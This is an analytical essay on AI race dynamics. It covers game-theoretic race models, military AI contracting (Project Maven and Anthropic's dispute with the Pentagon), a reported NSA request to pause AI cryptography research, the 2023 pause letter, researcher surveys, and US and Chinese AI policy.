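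### Whether it is dangerous to know a rival's progress

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, applied the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues to two states and removed one of its strongest assumptions, that the team with the higher score always wins. They had presented the work at conferences from 2021. Their model allows for luck, so a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and over 99% if m is 50.

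Cutting corners is more tempting when a small lead settles the race, so the risk generally rises with decisiveness (m). Decisiveness also determines whether it is dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities. States compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply if they find they are close. In an example with high enmity (0.9), open information is more dangerous than private information if m is above about 6 and safer if it is below.

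Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues about decisive races between bitter rivals, and their equations reduce to the earlier ones as m grows without limit. They also agree that states are never worse off for not knowing their own capability. The two models differ on races in which luck plays a large part, where Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness makes both sides more careful. Armstrong and colleagues had already found that openness can be safer at low enmity, which narrows the disagreement.

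They think luck matters most early in research. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the work had become secret and urgent. If AI follows the same course, governments should share what they know about each other's progress early on and become more cautious about sharing it towards the end.

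The historical evidence for the effect of information is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues give one example for each combination of a large or small gap and open or private knowledge. For a small gap and open knowledge, they cite the space race, in which the United States hurried to launch a satellite four months after the Soviet Union did. For a small gap and private knowledge, they cite South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. For a large gap and open knowledge, they note that most states can see they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up. For a large gap and private knowledge, they cite the missile gap, when the United States wrongly believed it was behind and built missiles quickly.

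The missile gap partly counts against the model. If the theory is right, a state that discovers it is far ahead should compete less, but the United States kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that it was far ahead, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. This does not refute the model, which is about precautions rather than numbers of missiles, but it does not support it either.

The model also assumes that both states know how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state may cut corners merely because it believes its rival thinks the race is decisive, and they warn that exaggerated talk of rapid progress can add to the danger. Their example, the excitement over language models in 2023, now looks like a poor one, but a false belief of this kind could still speed up a race.

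### One prize and one winner

All these models give the winner a very large prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race needs a clear finishing point, which is why nobody races for GDP. It argues that the only plausible finishing point for AI is a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, and that losing is much less frightening if the first advanced AI does not provide that advantage. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that it may not, since several countries could develop advanced AI at about the same time, or the losers could steal or rediscover the winner's methods.

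*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a divided prize to the 2013 model. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give part of any enormous profit to good causes, so they have less to fight over. Suppose each of two bitter rivals pledges half and regards the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. This in effect reduces their enmity from 1 to 0.625. If μ is 2 and they know each other's capabilities, the chance of a disaster falls from 42% to 28%. Each rival's expected result rises from 0.29 to 0.40 despite the donation, so both should want to sign. The promise is difficult to enforce, however, because a developer with such a large windfall might be powerful enough to break it.

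*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs and separates the effect of wanting to win from the effect of each lab bearing only part of the risk it creates. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk compared with a common rule. If the chance is 25%, it accounts for 44%. These figures depend on assumed inputs, but they suggest that labs would still go too fast if there were no single prize.

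Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its discoveries immediately. This does not contradict the information hazard of 2013, because sharing discoveries with a rival removes a lab's lead, whereas telling the rival how far ahead the lab is leaves the lead in place.

An enmity of 1, which means that a state considers losing the race as bad as an AI disaster, is also hard to believe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges this about its own model, noting that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. In the 2013 model, lower enmity makes the race safer.

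### A race that nobody can leave

The early models mostly leave out the choice between racing and halting. Armstrong and colleagues let a team take every precaution, but someone always builds the AI, and they assign no value to a world in which nobody does. In their example with a 42% risk, each of the two teams has an expected payoff of 0.29. Both would be better off with a mutual halt if each valued leaving the technology unbuilt at more than that, but the model cannot show whether they could arrange a halt or whether either would keep to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their model, where states cannot stay out of the race, although most real states have never started a nuclear weapons programme.

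Other early work left more room for restraint. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state holds off using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement if both states gain by keeping to it. Later models, including Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), let players pause.

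Emery-Xu and colleagues also treat each state as a single player with one capability and one set of preferences. They assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The model leaves out the separate interests of people within each state. In the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, a scientist who wanted money for his field helped persuade the leadership to expand, and his reasons would have been the same whatever the rival's capability.

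None of these models includes past spending. Teams start with a capability they paid nothing for, and developers choose between safe and unsafe work without considering whether to write off an earlier investment. Data centres and trained staff could affect the 2013 model only by raising a team's capability. If each team knew only its own capability, the team that had invested most would then take more precautions. The models can therefore support the argument that a rival will go on, but not the argument that too much money has already gone into AI to stop.

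## Researchers and military AI, 2017–2026

The early models treat each state or company as a single player. In practice, an army that wants AI depends on engineers who may refuse to build it and on companies that may turn down the contract. Since 2018, both engineers and companies have tried to limit military work, and the American government has usually found another supplier.

### China's plan and the American response

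In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerned research and industry, but it also called for closer links between civilian and military work, so that new AI methods would reach the armed forces quickly. American commentators often treat the plan as the start of the race.

In April 2017, three months before the Chinese plan came out, Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defence, set up Project Maven to bring machine learning into military intelligence. He wrote in his memo that the United States had to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Maven was therefore a response to what officials expected of rivals in general, not to the Chinese plan.

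In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Russia and China to ignore one, as the Soviet Union had ignored the ban on biological weapons.

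### Project Maven

Google joined Maven in September 2017. Its software was meant to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video, because the military was collecting far more footage than its analysts could watch. Most employees learned of the contract only in early 2018. By April more than 3,000 of them had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They wanted Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen employees resigned.

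Google replied that the software was for non-offensive uses and only flagged images for people to review. The signatories answered that once the military had the software, it could easily use it for other tasks, such as helping to choose targets. Most general-purpose AI can be adapted to new tasks in the same way.

In June 2018, under pressure from employees, Google told its staff that it would not renew its Maven contract when it ran out the following year. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. The principles still allowed work for armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

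Critics used the AI race with China to criticise Google. The company had recently opened an AI research centre in Beijing, and in March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China was indirectly benefiting the Chinese military.

Maven continued, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of the project, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Google's original contract had reportedly been worth at least $9 million.

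The argument that "somebody else will do my job" proved correct for engineers who resigned over Maven. Their protest may still have slowed the Pentagon, since Google was one of the world's strongest AI companies and its pledge on weapons lasted almost seven years. Nobody can observe what Maven would have become with Google's help.

### What AI professionals were willing to do

The protest made AI researchers look more hostile to the military than most of them were. In 2019 Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020). Of these, 38% were positive about working on Pentagon-funded projects, 39% were neutral and 24% were negative. The main attractions included interesting problems and unusual resources, and the strongest objection was to how the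 Pentagon would use the results.

Researchers' opposition to military AI depended heavily on the type of work. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. When asked about other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 58% were strongly opposed, compared with 6% for work on military logistics.

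Together, the surveys suggest that a company could staff most military projects but would meet real resistance over autonomous weapons. The Georgetown sample is small, though, and both surveys date from 2019, before the war in Ukraine and before general AI was of much use to an army. Opinion could have moved in either direction since.

### Why the companies came back

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They also wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supported national security.

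Hassabis and Manyika's argument is about which countries should lead, and it could justify military work even if the Chinese army had no AI programme. They did not point to any new Chinese weapon.

Google's American competitors had also been moving into defence. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and both Meta and Anthropic announced defence work that November. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. A company that kept its pledge would have left these customers to its domestic rivals. Google did not give this as a reason, and we cannot tell from its public statements how much it mattered.

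### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He tells senior staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

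Hegseth ordered the department to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any internal rule that the law does not require. He listed testing and certification among possible "blockers" and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

The strategy contains no estimate of either risk. Its public text does not name China or describe any rival's programme, though it has a classified annex. Hegseth also writes that the United States is already ahead. In the 2013 model of an AI race, a team with a large lead can take more precautions, so the size of the lead ought to affect how much danger the department accepts. The model leaves out the risk that an unreliable weapon may fail in battle or hit its own side, which also gives armies a reason for caution.

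In the strategy, Hegseth presents past spending as an opportunity. He plans to draw on the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI. The Pentagon can use capacity that others have already paid for, which makes military AI cheaper regardless of what China does but also makes the department dependent on a few companies.

### China's military programmes and both sides' spending

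The Chinese armed forces have a large AI programme. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, studied 343 AI contracts among the purchasing records that Chinese military units and state arms companies published in 2020. The buyers wanted AI for analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair, waging information warfare, and guiding autonomous vehicles. The Pentagon is interested in much the same uses. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined 2,857 contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that state-owned arms companies and research institutes still led the market, but that many newer private firms had joined it.

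China is a real rival in military AI, unlike the German bomb project of 1944, but its AI contracts and journal articles do not show it overtaking the United States. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviews dozens of Chinese journal articles in which defence experts worry about poor data, weak networks and systems that commanders could not trust. Some of these experts may have been arguing for bigger budgets, as American officers did during the missile gap.

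Official figures do not show whether the United States or China spends more on military AI. The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI in 2024 and the same amount in 2025. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, but this wider category includes the drones and ships themselves, so the request is not comparable with the earlier ones. China publishes a total defence budget, which was about 1.78 trillion yuan ($250 billion) in 2025, but no figure for AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that China's armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI in 2020.

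### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most serious attempt to limit military AI since Maven came from Anthropic, which was already working closely with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had been using the company's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

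In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's strategy then made such a clause standard in every AI contract. The wording mattered because American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave practical reasons for keeping the two limits. He said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it was unhappy with these terms.

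Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that he had many other suppliers and that they would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The court later noted that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

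Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in a message to staff, though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

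The Pentagon's case rested mainly on who controlled Claude. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) traces this fear partly to an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

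Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on more general grounds, arguing that an army cannot plan properly if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This is a reasonable basis for choosing a different supplier, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. It is less clear why the same concern should stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

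Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared, because once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not see it, change it or switch it off. Michael's conduct also made the danger look less urgent. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

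Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Covers manipulation by "any person" |
| Free speech | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
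| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the ban | One after the ban was enough |
| Result | Against the Pentagon | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin in California wrote that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no real reason to expect sabotage. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Even if the company could not alter an installed model, it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions.

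Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the broader law also required some intent to subvert or deceive. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts could both be right about the laws, because the laws define the risk differently. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law in her case. The courts disagree more directly about why the same officials acted as they did in the same few days.

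On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

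The arguments on both sides had little to do with China. Hegseth's strategy created a sense of urgency, but the dispute was about two uses of AI and whether a company could set conditions on the American government. Neither side proposed halting military AI in general.

The case changes what unilateral restraint may cost a company. Google gave up a contract in 2018 and otherwise carried on as before. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. The brief shows that some people at rival labs still wanted limits, but not how many, because the signatories were self-selected.

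### Rules for autonomous weapons

Governments could limit autonomous weapons for every supplier at once. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva to begin drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

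The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that officials want it operating by 1 October 2027, about a year before the Geneva experts are due to finish. By then the United States would have a headquarters, trained staff and suppliers with an interest in the weapons, which would make strict rules harder for it to accept. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because the same drone can be under human control or autonomous depending on its software.

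### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the American government reportedly wanted AI companies to stop some cryptography research that they wished to continue. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transactions, private messages and military secrets secure. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, is part of the department whose secretary had declared in January that speed wins.

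On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency wanted a small team to do any further research in close coordination with it. VandeHei (2026) gives a similar account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. At least three labs, including Google to a lesser extent, had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had paused.

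The evidence for the request comes from unnamed sources. Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA was challenging the reports.

The request was reportedly made partly because intelligence officials feared that Chinese spies could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. This reverses the usual argument against a halt, since the officials feared that China would get the technology because the United States continued the research.

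Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They had restricted access to the findings and were keeping their methods secret.

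The statement defended the research and did not announce a pause. The companies wrote that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that "American labs are not the only research labs." They had an obvious interest in this argument, since a pause would have taken away their control over decisions about their work.

They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports researchers taking care over when and how they disclose a weakness, but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a code because experts have spent years trying to break it. She also thinks no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that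 sells encryption products, so she too has a stake in the field, though her point about mathematics does not depend on it.

The disagreement is partly about probabilities. Suppose that a rival's attack would do damage of 10 if defenders had no warning and 4 if they did. If the labs halt, the rival has a 30% chance of finding the weakness on its own, so the expected damage is 3. If they continue, defenders get their warning, but the rival may also steal the work. Continuing is then better unless theft raises the rival's total chance above 75%, because 75% of 4 is also 3. Someone who shares Goldwasser's doubts might instead put the rival's chance of finding the weakness unaided at 80%. The expected damage is then 8 if the labs halt and at most 4 if they continue.

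The case for a pause is stronger when the labs are turning a known weakness into a finished attack than when they are still searching for a weakness. Once they have found one, defenders know that they must change their codes. A finished attack would tell defenders little more, but it would be far more useful to a thief. From what VandeHei reports, the labs may have been somewhere between these two stages.

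The American government had several reasons to favor this halt, though it rejected others. American banks, companies and agencies rely on the codes at risk, so the research endangered the United States itself. Only a few companies were doing the research, all within reach of American officials. The reported request would also have let some of the work continue under NSA oversight. The NSA breaks codes and might have wanted the method for itself, in which case it was seeking to control the research more than to end it. Nothing published so far shows whether that was a motive.

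Research has been halted before because a rival might benefit from it. In 1969 the biologist Matthew Meselson argued that the United States should not pioneer biological weapons, because other countries could copy them cheaply. Officials see autonomous drones and better intelligence systems differently, because they expect to gain more from having them than they would lose if China copied them. They could be wrong, particularly about AI models, which a thief can easily copy.

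The NSA reportedly asked only American companies for restraint, with no matching promise from China, even though the US government's military strategy treats moving too slowly as the greater danger.

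## The 2023 call for a pause and the policy of winning, 2023–2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Thousands of people signed the letter to ask all labs to pause their largest training runs, more than three years before the NSA reportedly asked American labs to pause one kind of research.

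The signatories wanted every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose it. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules. Other AI research and the sale of existing products could continue.

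The early signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Fortune (2023) also listed Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy, who each ran a smaller AI company. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

### Why no lab paused

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that he told the Senate in May that the company had no plans to start within six months. OpenAI may have done roughly what the signatories asked without agreeing to it. But nobody outside the company could check, and Google was meanwhile developing Gemini, which it released in December.

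Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies. He said many of their leaders had privately wanted a pause, but "no company can pause alone". If he was right, the labs were in an assurance game, and each needed only confidence that the others would pause too. However, his evidence is what executives told him in private, and an executive risks nothing by telling a campaigner that they would stop if the others did.

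Some labs later promised to pause if their own models reached specified danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July 2026 a panel of reviewers working for the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises. The institute has campaigned since 2023 for the labs to slow down.

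### Would China catch up?

Eric Schmidt, who had led the commission on AI and national security, opposed the pause because it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). The institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That may have been true, but it does not defend a longer pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI agreements, assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months, rather than six, to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because much of the follower's earlier progress came from copying the leader.

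Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, make a more careful case for the objection. They compare AI to the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, which had no finishing line and required each side to keep up constantly. If AI greatly speeds up economic growth, they argue, the country that has it first will keep pulling further ahead, and the side with the bigger economy tends to win large wars. Even a brief Chinese lead could be dangerous, because if Xi Jinping believed that China had caught up but would soon fall behind again, he might attack Taiwan while he could.

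The argument from growth is much stronger against a permanent halt than against a short one. Suppose AI would let China grow by 10% a year while the United States grew by 3%. After ten years China's economy would have grown by 93% relative to the American one, but after six months by only about 3%. The case against a six-month pause therefore depends on the danger to Taiwan. Prasad and Welch point to Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941, when its leaders thought their position would worsen with time. They do not show that a few months' lead in AI would influence Xi as strongly.

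Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, answered the objection in Time in mid-2023. She argued that one side can get ahead and win a classic arms race, but in this one "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully. One person considers sprinting because Bob, another member of the crowd, might sprint too and would be less careful, but a single sprinter could drown everyone.

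The two sides differ mainly over how great the danger is, which Grace's analogy represents as the thinness of the ice. Prasad and Welch make an exception in case fears for human survival become "overwhelming", and Grace accepts that the right choice depends on how much safer going slower would be. The analogy leaves open what to do if Bob is certain to sprint. In that case, standing still helps only if a second sprinter would make the ice more likely to break. Grace answers that people can talk to Bob, make commitments and watch whether he keeps his, and that they had barely tried.

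### How fast researchers want AI to go

Grace also led the best-known survey of AI researchers' views on the speed of progress. In late 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. The survey had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal.

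| Preferred rate of AI progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

The researchers were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. This removed the worry about China, since nobody could gain from another's restraint. Even so, only 35% wanted AI to slow down, while 39% wanted it to speed up. Rivalry therefore cannot be the only reason researchers resisted a pause.

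In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked 4,260 respondents whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. About 40% disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Some of those who disagreed may have been content with the present speed, so this does not show that 40% wanted a slowdown.

The London team's *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the 2023 survey chiefly for asking researchers to estimate the probability of human extinction, as though they had special knowledge of it. When the team asked people what worried them most about AI, only 3% named a threat to human existence. That result is compatible with the 2023 finding, since a person can think extinction fairly unlikely, worry about it somewhat, and worry about fraud more. Neither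 criticism applies to the 2023 survey's question about speed.

Both surveys may also have missed many opinions. About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and they analysed answers from only about 4% of those invited. A much smaller survey of 111 AI professionals, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that most safety researchers wanted human-level AI "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided.

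Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey question was about frontier AI, while the 2023 question was about AI in general, so comparing the two figures does not show a trend.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes one in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China.

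### How the objection became policy

The American government was already acting on the fear of losing its lead before the letter appeared. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The next month the Commerce Department stopped companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips, or the machines to make them, without a licence. Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, then made versions for China that fell just below the limits, and in October 2023 the department restricted those too.

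Export controls slow the rival, so in principle they could give the leader time to be cautious, as a bigger lead does in the 2013 model of an AI race. But some American advisers wanted to use the lead to go faster. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The government would give leading AI and data centre companies long-term contracts and priority for supplies.

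The commission's case depended on China also aiming to build AGI, but critics objected that the commission gave hardly any evidence of a Chinese government project to do so. The Manhattan Project was also an awkward precedent, because it began as a race against a German bomb effort that turned out to be small. Congress did not create the programme. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, but it aims to use AI in scientific research.

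In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could reason through hard problems almost as well as the best American ones. DeepSeek had said the final training run for the model underlying R1 cost less than $6 million, a figure that left out earlier research and the price of the chips. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

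People drew opposite conclusions from R1 about the export controls. Some thought the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the controls mattered more than ever, because a country with both good engineers and plenty of chips would be an even stronger rival. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. Hardly anyone in Washington concluded that the United States should slow down.

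The new administration had already revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The plan aimed for global dominance in AI by cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres, and selling American AI to allies. It also called for research into how AI models work, tests for dangers to national security, and stricter enforcement of the chip controls. The administration was thus willing to fund some safety research, but not to slow development.

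The administration was less consistent about chip exports. In the same month it let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip it had blocked in April, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. Supporters argued that China would remain dependent on American technology. But the sales would also help a country that the government described as too dangerous a rival for the United States to slow down. When industry leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump again cited China and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix).

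### What China said it was pursuing

Chinese leaders also speak of AI as a contest. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI was a strategic technology, that China had to master advanced chips and basic software, and that the risks were unprecedented. The official summary of the meeting stressed practical applications. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet issued in August 2025, aims to have AI devices and agents in use across more than 90% of the relevant parts of the economy and society by 2030. It does not set a date for building AGI or a goal of building it before the United States.

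In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls the Chinese strategy "fast follow". He thinks China accepts being one or two years behind in models while it spends an expected decade catching up in chips, and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. He reasons that Chinese leaders would not be so relaxed about coming second if they believed in superintelligence. Alexander says this account comes mostly from personal conversations, though it fits the published plans.

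Other evidence suggests Chinese interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to a kind of AI whose Chinese name can mean either AGI or just "general-purpose AI". DeepSeek says that its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, named superintelligence as his company's ultimate aim. Chinese companies could therefore be racing towards a goal that their government has not adopted, much as American labs were before 2024.

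A secretive government's published plans are not conclusive evidence of what it intends. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons while secretly expanding its own programme. But a project to build superintelligence would be harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory, and it would need an enormous number of advanced chips, which China is short of. On the public evidence, the Chinese state is trying to become self-sufficient and to use AI everywhere, rather than racing all-out to superintelligence.

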